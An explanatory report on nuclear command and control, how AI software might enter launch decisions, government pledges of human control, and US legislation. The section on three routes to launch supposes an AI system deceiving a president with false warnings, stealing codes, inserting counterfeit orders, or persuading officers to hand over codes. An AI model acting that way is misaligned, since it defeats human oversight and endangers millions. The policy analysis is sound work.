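# Human-only authority over nuclear launch as a safeguard against AI

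## How a nuclear launch is ordered and where AI could enter

Human-only authority over nuclear launch is the rule that a person, never a machine, must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Several governments have endorsed a version of it, and some members of the US Congress want to write one into law. Supporters see it as a safeguard against artificial intelligence because, if only people can decide to launch, an AI system that errs or turns against the people using it cannot fire the weapons. Whether they are right depends on how a state gets from a warning to a launch and what software does in that process.

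Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the system of people, sensors, computers and links through which a state detects an attack, decides whether to use nuclear weapons and sends the order. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) counts more than 250 components in the US system, including satellites, radars, airborne command posts and telephone lines. The United States built it piece by piece from the 1950s onward, and much of it is outdated.

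### From warning to launch

Outsiders know more about the American procedure than about any other country's. Peter Feaver, a political scientist who testified on it to the US Senate in 2017, pointed out that it can start with the military waking the president or the president waking the military. Cold War planners designed it for a surprise Soviet attack, so it works fastest when the military starts it.

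If Russia fired long-range missiles, infrared sensors on US satellites would detect the heat of the rocket engines almost at once. Ground stations would process the data and send it to the joint US-Canadian aerospace command (NORAD) in Colorado, Strategic Command in Nebraska, which runs the US nuclear forces, and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Warning teams would then tell their commanders how confident they were that an attack was under way. According to Knight-Boyle's *All the King's Weapons* (2025), a Federation of American Scientists study, ground radars in places such as Alaska and Greenland could detect the missiles in mid-flight about ten minutes after launch. The radars rely on different physics from the infrared sensors, so a fault that causes a false signal in one should not cause one in the other.

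Officers would normally add more senior people to an emergency conference as the evidence of an attack gets stronger. In a massive surprise attack, the officer in charge at the Pentagon centre or the head of Strategic Command would probably bring in the president immediately, which may be before radars have detected anything. The defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would join if they could be reached. They can advise the president but have no veto, and the president need not consult them.

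When discussion turns to nuclear options, the Pentagon centre opens a formal "decision conference". A military aide who follows the president everywhere carries the "football", a satchel containing a book of strike plans that lawyers have vetted in advance. Knight-Boyle says the satchel also holds secure communications equipment, but Lewis and Tertrais (2019), whose *The Finger on the Button* compares launch procedures in all nine nuclear-armed states, say it is not a communication device. The president can pick a plan, ask for a new one, or wait. Planners can improvise a strike with a few weapons fairly quickly, but not one with hundreds.

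To give the order, the president reads out a code from a plastic card called the "biscuit". The code proves the president's identity to the officer at the other end but does not itself launch any missiles. The Pentagon centre then converts the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, containing the chosen plan, the launch time, codes that authenticate the order and codes that unlock the missiles and warheads. Sending it takes about a minute.

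Launch crews compare the authentication codes with codes from a sealed card in their own safe. For land-based missiles, five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50. The two officers in a crew turn their keys together to cast one vote, and two votes launch the missiles. On a submarine, a launch requires four officers. Nobody can recall a missile after launch.

Launch crews check that the order is genuine, but they have no way to find out whether the warning behind it was true. Although US officers have a duty to refuse an illegal order, the Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of Congress, expects legal doubts to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to refusal.

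After the order, launching takes an estimated two minutes for land-based missiles and about 15 for submarines. These commonly used figures come from the command-and-control specialist Bruce Blair and appear in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). A newer edition omits them, and they are best treated as one expert's estimates, not official figures. Flight times are less disputed. A missile takes around 30 minutes to reach the United States from Russian territory, and perhaps half that from a submarine near the coast. A president who wants to retaliate before the warheads land has to fit the whole process into that time, and some analysts estimate that this leaves under ten minutes for the decision itself.

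US policy allows the president to wait until after a nuclear attack to respond, and submarines at sea would probably survive one. Dumbacher notes in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that the Biden administration confirmed in 2022 that presidents need not rely on launching under attack. But silo-based missiles are vulnerable, and former defence secretary William Perry and Tom Collina have argued that US policy pushes presidents towards firing them before an attack lands. The ten-minute limit applies only to that option, though the system took shape around it.

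If the president wakes the military instead, there is no deadline for a decision. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that he would have wanted to know why the president was asking about nuclear weapons before going any further. This process is slower and safer because many people have to cooperate and each can ask questions.

### Who gives the order in the other eight states

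According to the Nautilus Institute's *NC3 Decision Making*, a single leader appears to hold authority over nuclear use in practically every nuclear-armed state. Lewis and Tertrais broadly support this, with Pakistan and Israel as partial exceptions. The table shows the arrangements they described in February 2019, some of which may have changed since.

| State | Who can order nuclear use | What outsiders do not know |
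|---|---|---|
| Russia | The president | Whether a launch also needs the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff |
| United Kingdom | The prime minister | The identity of the deputies whom the prime minister may secretly appoint |
| France | The president | The full emergency line of succession |
| China | The Central Military Commission, in practice probably Xi Jinping alone | Whether the Communist Party's top committee has a say, and who would take over |
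| Israel | The prime minister with at least one other person, probably the defence minister | Most of it, since Israel does not discuss its arsenal; in particular, whether the other person approves the order or only confirms it |
| India | The prime minister, as chair of a political council | Whether the national security adviser must also act |
| Pakistan | A body of five civilians and four officers under the prime minister, by consensus or, failing that, majority | Whether the civilians or the officers would prevail |
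| North Korea | Kim Jong Un | What happens if he dies or loses contact |

These answers all concern authority, the recognised right to order a launch. Launch ability, the practical power to make a weapon fire, usually belongs to officers and crews much lower in the chain of command. Blair described a late Soviet system in which the president and the defence minister had the right to use the weapons, while the chief of the General Staff and the force commanders together had the ability. This division is deliberate, and neither group could do much without the other.

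### Always and never

All these arrangements respond to what Feaver calls the "always/never" dilemma. Nuclear weapons must always fire when the legitimate leader orders it, and never otherwise. They must fire on that order even after a surprise attack has killed commanders and cut communications, because otherwise they may not deter.

Nuclear states want their weapons always to launch when properly ordered and never to launch otherwise, but measures that help with one aim tend to hurt the other. A lock that needs a code from headquarters stops a rogue crew from launching, but it also stops a loyal crew whose headquarters has been destroyed. Pre-delegation, which means giving commanders launch authority in advance in case they lose contact with the leader, addresses the loyal crew's problem but increases the number of people who could start a war. The United States gave its combatant commanders,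 the heads of its major military commands, such authority from 1957 to 1968. The NORAD commander held a narrower version from 1965 until 1992: he had to try repeatedly to reach the civilian leaders first, and could use only low-yield defensive weapons on US or Canadian territory or waters. Lewis and Tertrais recount that in the first decades of the nuclear age, the air force's bomber command leaned towards "always", while the civilian Atomic Energy Commission and later President Kennedy leaned towards "never". Each nuclear state has chosen its own balance and changed it over time.

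A human-only rule helps ensure that nuclear weapons are never launched without authorization, but a state that obeys it strictly cannot retaliate once nobody with authority is alive or reachable. How much a government minds this depends on how confident it is that its leaders and submarines would survive a first strike, which largely explains why some states might find the rule easier to accept than others.

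### What "AI" covers

Public debate uses the one word for at least three kinds of software, and they fail differently.

Fixed-rule automation takes a set action when conditions specified by its designers are met. The vote count in a missile squadron works this way. According to one account that Lewis and Tertrais cite, so do Chinese launch procedures, which abort automatically if any verification step goes wrong. The Soviet Perimeter system, which Russia inherited, also depends on preset conditions and can pass on launch orders after the leadership has been cut off. Engineers can test such a system against every condition they thought of, but the danger lies in situations they did not foresee.

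A machine-learning classifier has no such list. It learns statistical patterns from many labelled examples and uses them to sort new cases. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 for the US Space Force. To weed out false tracks, the software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile. Somebody has to choose how sure the software must be before it discards a track. If the threshold is low, it discards more real missiles, and if the threshold is high, more false tracks reach the operators, so setting it raises the always/never problem again. Dumbacher points out that good training data for an early-warning model is also difficult to produce.

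Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets them summarise reports, answer questions and draft plans. Their output reads fluently whether or not it is correct. Dumbacher thinks most current US upgrades simply replace analogue equipment with digital, and that the likely exceptions are in nuclear planning, the merging of intelligence data and early warning. A classifier suits early warning, while a language model would be most useful in planning and intelligence. Its mistakes there would be in readable prose, which is harder to test than a classifier's yes-or-no answer.

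A ban on AI that covered fixed-rule automation would prohibit equipment that has been in service for decades, while a ban on language models alone would not cover Perimeter. Chris McGuire, a former US official, suggested in 2021 that the government renounce AI for nuclear decisions. In *Nukes and AI*, a ChinaTalk podcast transcript, he complains that people misstate the idea as "no AI in NC3" (nuclear command, control and communications), which he calls "profoundly wrong". He thinks AI belongs throughout warning and detection, and that only the decision to use the weapons has to stay with the president.

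### Three ways to a launch

Any of these kinds of software could cause a launch in three ways: a state gives it the authority to launch, it gains the ability to launch, or it influences what the people in charge believe.

Giving AI the authority to launch would mean letting software fire or unlock the weapons once preset conditions hold. The Soviet Perimeter system comes closest among known systems, though Lewis and Tertrais distinguish it from the fully automatic "Dead Hand" that Soviet planners imagined and, on their account, never put into service. They also suspect that North Korea may have arranged some automatic response because it feared a strike on its leadership. A human-only rule is meant to keep software from having this authority, and would do so if every nuclear state obeyed it.

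An AI system might instead gain the ability to launch without being given the authority, for instance by stealing codes, inserting a counterfeit order or tampering with the equipment between the president and the missile. This would be difficult, because a forged order needs valid codes and has to get past crews who compare them with their own. Still, Knight-Boyle warns that isolation from the internet protected the old American equipment and that modernisation will expose it more, and Cortino and Murphy list interference with orders among the ways AI could compromise NC3. A declaration that only people may decide would not physically obstruct such an attack, so locks, codes and the requirement for several people to act together are just as necessary with or without one.

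The remaining route is through a false belief, which requires no break-in and no transfer of power. The president looks at the evidence, concludes that an attack is under way and gives a real order, which the crews correctly find to be authentic. But the evidence was wrong. A classifier may have mislabelled a track, or a summary may have left out an analyst's doubts. Cortino and Murphy add that AI-enabled cyberattacks on warning systems could look like the start of a strike, perhaps with the wrong country blamed. Dumbacher, who worked on the 2024 US-Chinese statement about human control while in government, names inaccurate information fed into intelligence or command systems as the key AI risk. An AI system could mislead the president through deliberate deception or by mistake, and in either case the human-only rule would have been followed.

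Some safeguards exist. The president can wait, satellites and radars check each other, and defenders of the current posture argue that no president is likely to read an ambiguous warning as an all-out attack. These safeguards work only if the people involved have some evidence that did not pass through the faulty system, and enough time to examine it. The three paths can also combine. For example, software that persuaded officers to hand over their codes would have gained the ability to launch by changing what the officers believed.

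## What governments have promised about human control

No treaty forbids a state from letting software launch its nuclear weapons. Governments have instead issued statements, most of them since 2022 and none legally binding. The governments agree that a person must stay in control but differ over what that person must control. Some promise only that a person will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Others extend this to the work leading up to the decision and the work of carrying it out, and the broadest statements cover the whole nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system, from sensors to launch orders.

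A promise of human control is relevant to the risk of an AI system misleading a president only if it covers warning, intelligence and planning. The table lists the main texts by date. Resolution 80/23 is the usual name for the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), and the Shenzhen row is based on a television interview with Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary.

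| Date | Text | What it requires | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Joint commitment by the United States, Britain and France | "Human control and involvement" | All actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
| October 2022 | US Nuclear Posture Review | A human "in the loop" | The same actions, for the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons |
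| February 2023 | US Political Declaration on military AI, first version | As in July 2022 | As in July 2022 |
| November 2023 | The same declaration, in the version other states endorsed | No nuclear commitment | None |
| September 2024 | "Blueprint for Action" from a summit in Seoul | As in July 2022 | As in July 2022 |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi at Lima | Human control | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" |
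| December 2025 | UN resolution 80/23 | Human control and oversight | All NC3 systems, with or without AI |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi at Shenzhen, according to Bessent | A human "involved" | Major military operations |
| December 2026 | Members of the nuclear ban treaty, addressing nuclear-armed states | Human control | The weapons, with a warning about AI in command and early-warning systems |

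### The 2022 formula

The United States, Britain and France published their commitment to human control in a working paper for the 2022 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most countries have agreed never to acquire nuclear weapons. They presented the commitment as long-standing policy. Three months later, the Pentagon included a version of it in the Nuclear Posture Review, which sets out a US administration's nuclear policy.

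A human in the loop has to act before a process can continue. This is stricter than "involvement", which a person might satisfy by watching a screen. The most important word in both texts is "informing". Satellite data, intelligence assessments and strike plans all inform a president's decision, so the wording covers the stages at which a faulty or hostile AI system could create a false belief. No later joint statement made only by nuclear-armed states covers as much.

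How far the commitment reaches in practice depends on the word "critical", which the three governments left undefined. The software mentioned earlier discards false tracks before they get to missile-warning operators. If it discarded the track of a real missile, that would plainly affect what the president hears. On a strict reading, a person should therefore approve every discard, which would defeat the purpose of the filter. On a loose reading, it is enough that a person chose the filter's threshold months earlier. The wording allows both readings, and each government decides in secret which to apply.

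Britain had already made a slightly different promise in June 2022, when its Ministry of Defence committed to keeping "human political control" of the country's nuclear weapons at all times, however it used AI in its strategic systems. This is more specific about who must be in control, since it means elected leaders rather than any officer. It does not cover the information those leaders receive.

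In February 2023 the United States tried to get other states to join the commitment. The first version of its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy repeated the nuclear sentence almost word for word. The United States dropped that sentence from the version it published in November 2023, which more than 50 states went on to endorse. Most of the governments it hoped to recruit had no nuclear weapons, which may explain the cut. States that endorsed the declaration therefore promised nothing about nuclear weapons, and anyone who cites it as a nuclear pledge is relying on the February version.

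The sentence appeared again in September 2024, in the "Blueprint for Action" that about 60 governments endorsed at the Seoul summit on military AI. China attended the summit but did not endorse the document. The document covers much more than nuclear weapons, so China may have objected to other parts of it.

### Lima

Two months later China did accept a much shorter sentence. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, and according to the White House they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2024) noted in *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* that the two countries had never made such a declaration before. The White House statement also called for prudence with military AI in general. Beijing's summary also included the nuclear point, and the UN General Assembly later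 recorded it as an affirmation by both governments. But each side published its own summary, and the leaders signed no joint document.

Outsiders know little about how the two sides arrived at the sentence. The United States had publicly sought such a pledge since at least May 2024, when Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, invited China and Russia to match the American, British and French commitment. American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva the same month. In July, China suspended its separate arms control talks with Washington in protest at US weapons sales to Taiwan. The leaders were probably able to agree on the sentence despite that freeze because it required very little of either of them. Xi probably holds the final say over Chinese nuclear weapons, and he had no obvious motive to give that authority to a machine.

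The Lima sentence omits the words "informing and executing", which appear in the 2022 formula, so it covers only the decision itself. A state could let software detect an attack, judge whether it was real, draw up the options and recommend one, and still keep the promise as long as a person made the choice. Read literally, the sentence would also let software carry out the order. The two governments did not define human control, provide for any checks, or set up a body to take the subject further. The statement also does not address inaccurate information, the risk that worries Dumbacher most.

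### The votes at the United Nations

In July 2025, Mexico began consultations on a broader UN resolution, which would apply human control to entire NC3 systems. Its delegate introduced the draft on 30 October and stressed that it would cost nothing and create no new mechanism or process, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). The committee, which handles disarmament, approved the draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. On 1 December the full General Assembly adopted it by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions.

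In the resolution, the Assembly "demands" that states maintain human control and oversight over NC3 systems, though it has no power to enforce this. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies under which AI-equipped systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It then asks states to report voluntarily, without compromising national security, on how they are implementing those policies. None of the earlier texts included such a request.

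No nuclear-armed state voted in favour. The record of the vote in the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) shows France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States among the nine against, with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained. RSIS's *Global governance of the AI nuclear nexus*, a commentary from a Singapore think tank, summarises most of the reasons:

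- Russia thought it premature to discuss the subject in the General Assembly before the nuclear-weapon states had discussed it among themselves.
- The United States, Britain and France objected that the text did not reflect the benefits AI could bring to NC3.
- China's reasoning was similar to that of the other nuclear-weapon states, although it only abstained.
- Pakistan complained that the text ignored AI risks outside NC3, and also the differences in how nuclear states run these systems and what they disclose about them.

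India gave its own reasons in the committee. According to the transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), its delegate said that humans would take any decision to use nuclear weapons, but that states had no common understanding of some of the concepts in the text. He added that AI might improve NC3 and that the UN should not stigmatise a whole technology. Israel's delegate explained his country's votes on two other resolutions at the same meeting but did not mention this one. North Korea's reasons are unknown.

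The complaint about benefits is largely accurate. The resolution mentions opportunities only once, in connection with using AI to verify disarmament, and doesn't address whether better software might catch a false alarm. Japan, which has no nuclear weapons, abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. Switzerland made much the same criticism but voted in favour, though it abstained on a paragraph listing malfunctions, intrusions and AI "hallucinations" (false outputs that sound plausible). Its delegate thought the paragraph confused ordinary digital faults with problems specific to AI and might imply that an AI error could directly cause a nuclear incident. Egypt had the opposite complaint, that Mexico had given up too much of its original ambition to seek votes it did not get.

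According to *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025), the US delegation's warning of a "global governance regime" for AI was about a separate resolution on military AI in general, although people sometimes attach it to this vote. The United States had supported a text similar to that separate resolution the year before. *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* (Bjertén and Varella, 2025) adds that the delegation called trying to decide the future of AI at the UN a violation of national sovereignty. That hostility makes it harder to imagine Washington accepting any UN rules on AI in NC3.

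The Assembly also put the subject on the agenda for its 2026 session. India repeated at the session that humans should decide on nuclear use, as News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) reported in October. It is unclear whether members voted on a successor to resolution 80/23.

On 4 December 2026, the 75 states that have renounced nuclear weapons by ratifying the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons ended its first review conference by calling on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure* (2026), they also warned about AI in command and early-warning systems. The other texts cover early warning only by implication. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, so the governments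 with the most demanding position could not negotiate it with them there.

### Shenzhen

The United States and China had meanwhile returned to the subject, this time without mentioning nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Bessent told CNBC that both leaders had agreed that humans should "always be involved" in military decisions made by "SI", short for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. He said SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" and that no major operation should start without a human being involved. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, reported his remarks.

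The Chinese version is different. The Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), citing the state news agency Xinhua, reported Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control. In this account, Xi was making a proposal to Trump about AI as a whole and did not mention military operations. Trump told NBC only that the two had agreed that guardrails for AI were good.

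No joint text has appeared in the reports. Bessent's phrase "when it says that both sides agree" might refer to a document, but he may have been speaking loosely. If his account is right, the understanding covers far more than Lima did, because it applies to conventional war too, and a nuclear strike would surely count as a major military operation. But "involved" is a weak word. An officer who approves a set of launch conditions in advance is involved, and so is one who presses a button because a screen tells him to. Bessent even referred to decisions "that SI makes", which implies that the software decides and a person takes part. It would be unfair to read a television interview as closely as a treaty, but without a published text, no better source is available.

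At a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to create a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). That is more follow-up than the Lima meeting produced. Neither arrangement is specifically about AI in nuclear command, though crisis communications could help if one side's software raised a false alarm about the other.

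### Does the US promise still stand, and has Russia made one?

A Nuclear Posture Review states the policy of the administration that writes it, and Trump has no obligation to keep Biden's. The principle that a person must carry out the president's decision has firmer support, because Congress wrote it into law in December 2024. Congress has not done the same for the word "informing". The preamble to General Assembly resolution 80/23 attributes the "informing and executing" formula only to France and Britain, although the United States made that commitment with them in 2022. It mentions the United States only alongside China, for the narrower Lima sentence. This may mean that the United States no longer wanted its name on the wider promise, or just that the drafters did not want to name it twice.

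In a July 2026 speech, published as *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), Arms Control Association director Daryl Kimball quoted the head of US Strategic Command as saying that AI and machine learning are "now integral" to the command's mission and help it interpret vast streams of data. That doesn't break the 2022 promise, which allows AI to inform decisions if a person stays involved. Kimball worries that the software's speed will erode human oversight of both the plans and the decisions. The safest conclusion is that the United States still accepts that a person must decide, but nobody outside the government can be sure whether it still considers itself bound by the rest of the promise.

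Russia has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals and does not appear to have made any equivalent promise. Its published nuclear doctrine, revised in November 2024, reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president. This establishes who has launch authority in normal conditions, but does not limit what machines may do. Russia did not take up Dean's invitation. Its stated reason for voting against resolution 80/23 concerned the forum, so the vote is weak evidence of its position on the substance. Russia may also be cautious because a demand for human control over every NC3 system would invite questions about Perimeter.

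On the day of the Trump–Xi meeting, Vladimir Putin joined both leaders for a summit and a joint declaration. They repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set no date for it. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* describes no clause on AI. Putin said that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would have to comply with it.

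### Are promises that nobody can check worth having?

Sceptics have good reason to doubt that these pledges change much. A leader with sole authority over a country's nuclear weapons rarely wants to share it with a general, let alone a computer, and so is promising only what they already want to do.

Rivals also cannot check whether a state is keeping the promise. Under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, each side could visit the other's bases and count warheads on missiles, and satellites could count silos. Software can't be checked this way. A system that waits for a person and one that does not may run on identical computers, and an update could turn one into the other overnight. Nuclear states also keep NC3 isolated and secret, because showing it to a rival would reveal how to attack it. Even sharing all the code would not show whether the person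 in the loop thinks about the recommendation or just accepts it. The precedent for inspections has also weakened, since New START expired in early 2026.

A state that fears for its leaders' survival has the strongest motive to break a human-only promise, and it would probably do so in secret. The Soviet Union built Perimeter because its leaders wanted to be sure they could retaliate after losing contact with their forces, whether or not Washington knew, and it kept quiet about the system. Defenders can answer that checking matters most when a state would gain from cheating in secret, and that a state would want to advertise an automatic counter-strike because it deters an enemy only if the enemy knows about it. This argument is reasonable for states whose main aim is deterrence.

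A second defence is that the pledges set a norm. Officials can cite them when a contractor or general proposes to automate one more step, and a government caught breaking its word would suffer some political damage. Voting at the UN gives this some support. Six nuclear states voted against a non-binding resolution, which they had no need to do if such texts had no effect. RSIS suggests that they wanted to avoid the expectations that even a non-binding text can create. But the vote also supports the sceptics, because it suggests that nuclear states accept the wording that constrains them least and resist wording that might change how their systems work.

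The 2024 Lima statement offers little evidence for the hope that promises lead to talks. The incident channel came almost two years later, under a different president, and was due more to general alarm about AI than to the statement. Wider forums have not done much better. Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) notes that the NPT review conference ended in May 2026 without consensus.

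Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev made an older pledge in 1985, when they agreed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Two years later they signed a treaty abolishing a whole class of missiles, with inspections. The five NPT nuclear-weapon states repeated the pledge in January 2022, and within two months Russia had invaded Ukraine and was making nuclear threats. Kimball called its latest repetition, at Shenzhen, "positive" but asked for "much more than rhetoric". The pledge seems to have helped when both leaders already wanted to go further, but not to have restrained anyone otherwise.

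The "executing" half of the 2022 formula might one day be partly verifiable. If a launch physically requires a person to turn a key or close a switch, and no software can bypass that step, an inspector could in principle examine the hardware, though few states would let a rival that close. The "informing" half is much harder to verify, because an inspector who visited every launch centre would still not learn whether a language model had written the president's briefing.

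## What US law and bills would forbid

A statute would be harder for a later president to drop than any of these promises, and members of Congress have sought one since 2023. As of early December 2026, no American law appears to forbid the armed forces from letting software launch a nuclear weapon. Congress has enacted only a statement of policy on the subject. A Senate committee has put a prohibition in its draft of this year's defence bill, which the House and Senate are still negotiating.

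### The 2023 bill

In spring 2023, Democratic senator Ed Markey and three House members, Democrats Ted Lieu and Don Beyer and Republican Ken Buck, introduced a bill to stop AI from launching nuclear weapons, the *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* (U.S. Senate, 2023). Most of the bill would have had no legal effect. It lists findings, including the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review's sentence about a human in the loop, and records the "sense of Congress" that AI should not make any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. A sense of Congress is an official opinion and is not legally binding.

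The bill's binding part would have barred federal agencies from spending money to use "an autonomous weapons system that is not subject to meaningful human control" to launch a nuclear weapon or to select or engage targets for such a launch. Congress often legislates this way because it controls federal money, and officials cannot lawfully spend it on something Congress has prohibited. The ban would have applied to every agency in every future year, without exceptions. But it covered only money for using such a system, so the Pentagon could probably have kept designing and building one as long as it never put it into service.

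The scope of the ban would have depended on two definitions. Its sponsors took their definition of "autonomous weapons system" from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. It covers a system that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. They defined "meaningful human control" as human control of the selection and engagement of targets, and of the time, location and manner of use.

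People who write about military AI usually expect meaningful human control to mean that a person understands the situation, has time to judge it and can refuse. The bill required none of that. An officer who entered a target and a launch time because a screen recommended them would have had meaningful human control under the bill's definition.

The definitions also narrow the second purpose. An autonomous weapons system must be able to both select and engage targets, so the spending ban would probably not have covered planning software that uses AI to list nuclear targets but cannot fire anything. But the ban never mentions AI, so it would have applied to older forms of automation as much as to machine learning.

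The Senate sent the bill to committee on 1 May 2023, and it died on 3 January 2025, when that Congress ended, according to *S1394* (2023), a record from the legislative tracker BillTrack50. The House version also died, although it had five Republicans and 20 Democrats as cosponsors, according to the American Institute of Physics page *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act*.

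### What Congress enacted in 2024

In December 2024, Congress passed section 1638 as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets policy for the armed forces, for fiscal year 2025. *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI legislation, reproduces the section, which has two parts.

The first part is another sense of Congress, mostly favourable to AI. In it, Congress states that AI could help secure early warning networks and strategic communications, make planning more efficient, and model how weapons work, provided that AI does not make the country's most important weapons easier to compromise.

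The second part is a statement of US policy that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". Congress named three things to protect: the functioning of the weapons, the validation of communications from command authorities, and "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President".

A positive human action is a deliberate act without which nothing happens, similar to the act of a human in the loop. If software starts a launch and gives a crew sixty seconds to cancel it, the crew has a veto, but the missile can fly without anyone taking a positive action. The principle applies only to carrying out the president's decision, not to how the president reached it.

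Validation of communications includes launch crews checking the codes in an order, which protects against counterfeit orders. None of the international pledges mentions it.

The section has little legal force. It is part of an enacted law and remains US policy until Congress changes it, but its key verb is "should", and Congress gave no official a duty, deadline or reporting requirement and set no limit on spending. AGORA's summary uses the word "requires", which overstates the section's force. A court might rely on the section to interpret another, ambiguous law. A defence secretary who ignored it would face awkward questions from Congress but would not have broken a prohibition.

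### The 2026 bills

Several members of Congress, most of them Democrats, proposed actual prohibitions in 2026. Their nuclear clauses look alike but forbid different steps.

Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act in March. The bill would bar the Department of Defense from using AI "to execute the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to CongressDocket's summary, *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*. The *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) from Slotkin's office instead explains the ban as keeping the *decision* "solely with the Commander in Chief, not machines". Deciding on a launch and executing it are different steps, since software could execute a launch that a president had ordered. CBS News' *Slotkin proposes legislation to limit Defense Department's use of AI* quotes Slotkin's own description, that "a human is on the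 switch", which fits the wording about execution better. The text published by the U.S. Senate (2026) lets the defence secretary temporarily waive the bill's limits on autonomous weapons, but not its nuclear ban.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, would go further by forbidding the department to use AI to execute a nuclear launch or detonation, or to select targets for nuclear weapons. A separate section would allow AI to support analysis and make recommendations as long as it does not replace "accountable human judgment". For uses the bill classes as high-consequence, a senior official would have to approve the system in writing after realistic testing and a legal review. The people responsible for the system would need training in how it fails and the practical ability to override it.

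Gillibrand's bill is also the only one of these with a provision aimed at AI that works against its users. Companies that supply the department with advanced models would have to report newly discovered deceptive behaviour, evasion of safeguards or unauthorised autonomous action, generally within seven days. Oddly, the bill lists selecting nuclear targets and executing a launch among the high-consequence uses of AI that need approval, but also bans both outright. Presumably the drafters wanted a fallback in case the ban did not survive.

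Chris Coons and Jack Reed, senior Democrats on defence in the Senate, introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) on 8 June. It would bar the defence secretary from using autonomy or AI "for the decision to initiate the launch of a nuclear weapon", except as another statute may provide. "Autonomy" includes any capability that lets a system act automatically, so the ban would cover fixed-rule automation as well as machine learning. The bill would otherwise make it Pentagon policy to "maximize" the use of these technologies. Its many exceptions, from mines to unarmed vehicles, apply to its review process and not to the nuclear ban. A memo obtained by Axios (*Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI*, 2026) describes the bill's general requirement for human oversight as lasting only until AI reaches "a reliability threshold", but the nuclear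 ban has no such limit.

In July, Beyer introduced a House bill with another Democrat, Sara Jacobs, and a Republican, Tom Barrett. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that it would require human oversight of intentionally lethal uses of AI weapons and, for the first five years, make commanders check AI-generated targets against a non-AI source. Missile defence would be exempt. The check is an unusual idea and a good one, because a person who sees only the software's output has no basis for correcting it.

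### Where the ban stands now

The Senate Armed Services Committee took up the Coons–Reed text in June in its draft of the fiscal 2027 NDAA. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would prohibit the use of autonomy or AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The committee added "detonation", presumably to cover weapons that are not launched in the usual sense, such as bombs dropped from aircraft. It left out Gillibrand's ban on AI targeting.

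The Republican majority accepted this language into the draft's base text, so the ban has some bipartisan support. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) linked the committee's new interest in regulating military AI to the dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic. The committee approved the whole bill 18 to 9, as O'Shaughnessy and Oyer reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026).

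The bill then stalled in the Senate, where a vote to begin debate failed on 14 July with 50 senators for and 46 against, short of the 60 votes needed (LegiScan, *US SB4784*, 2026). Senate leaders withdrew the attempt later that month (BillTrack50, 2026). Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and take over in January. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) identifies defence spending and possible renewed military action against Iran as the hardest disputes over the bill, which suggests that disputes over AI did not hold it up.

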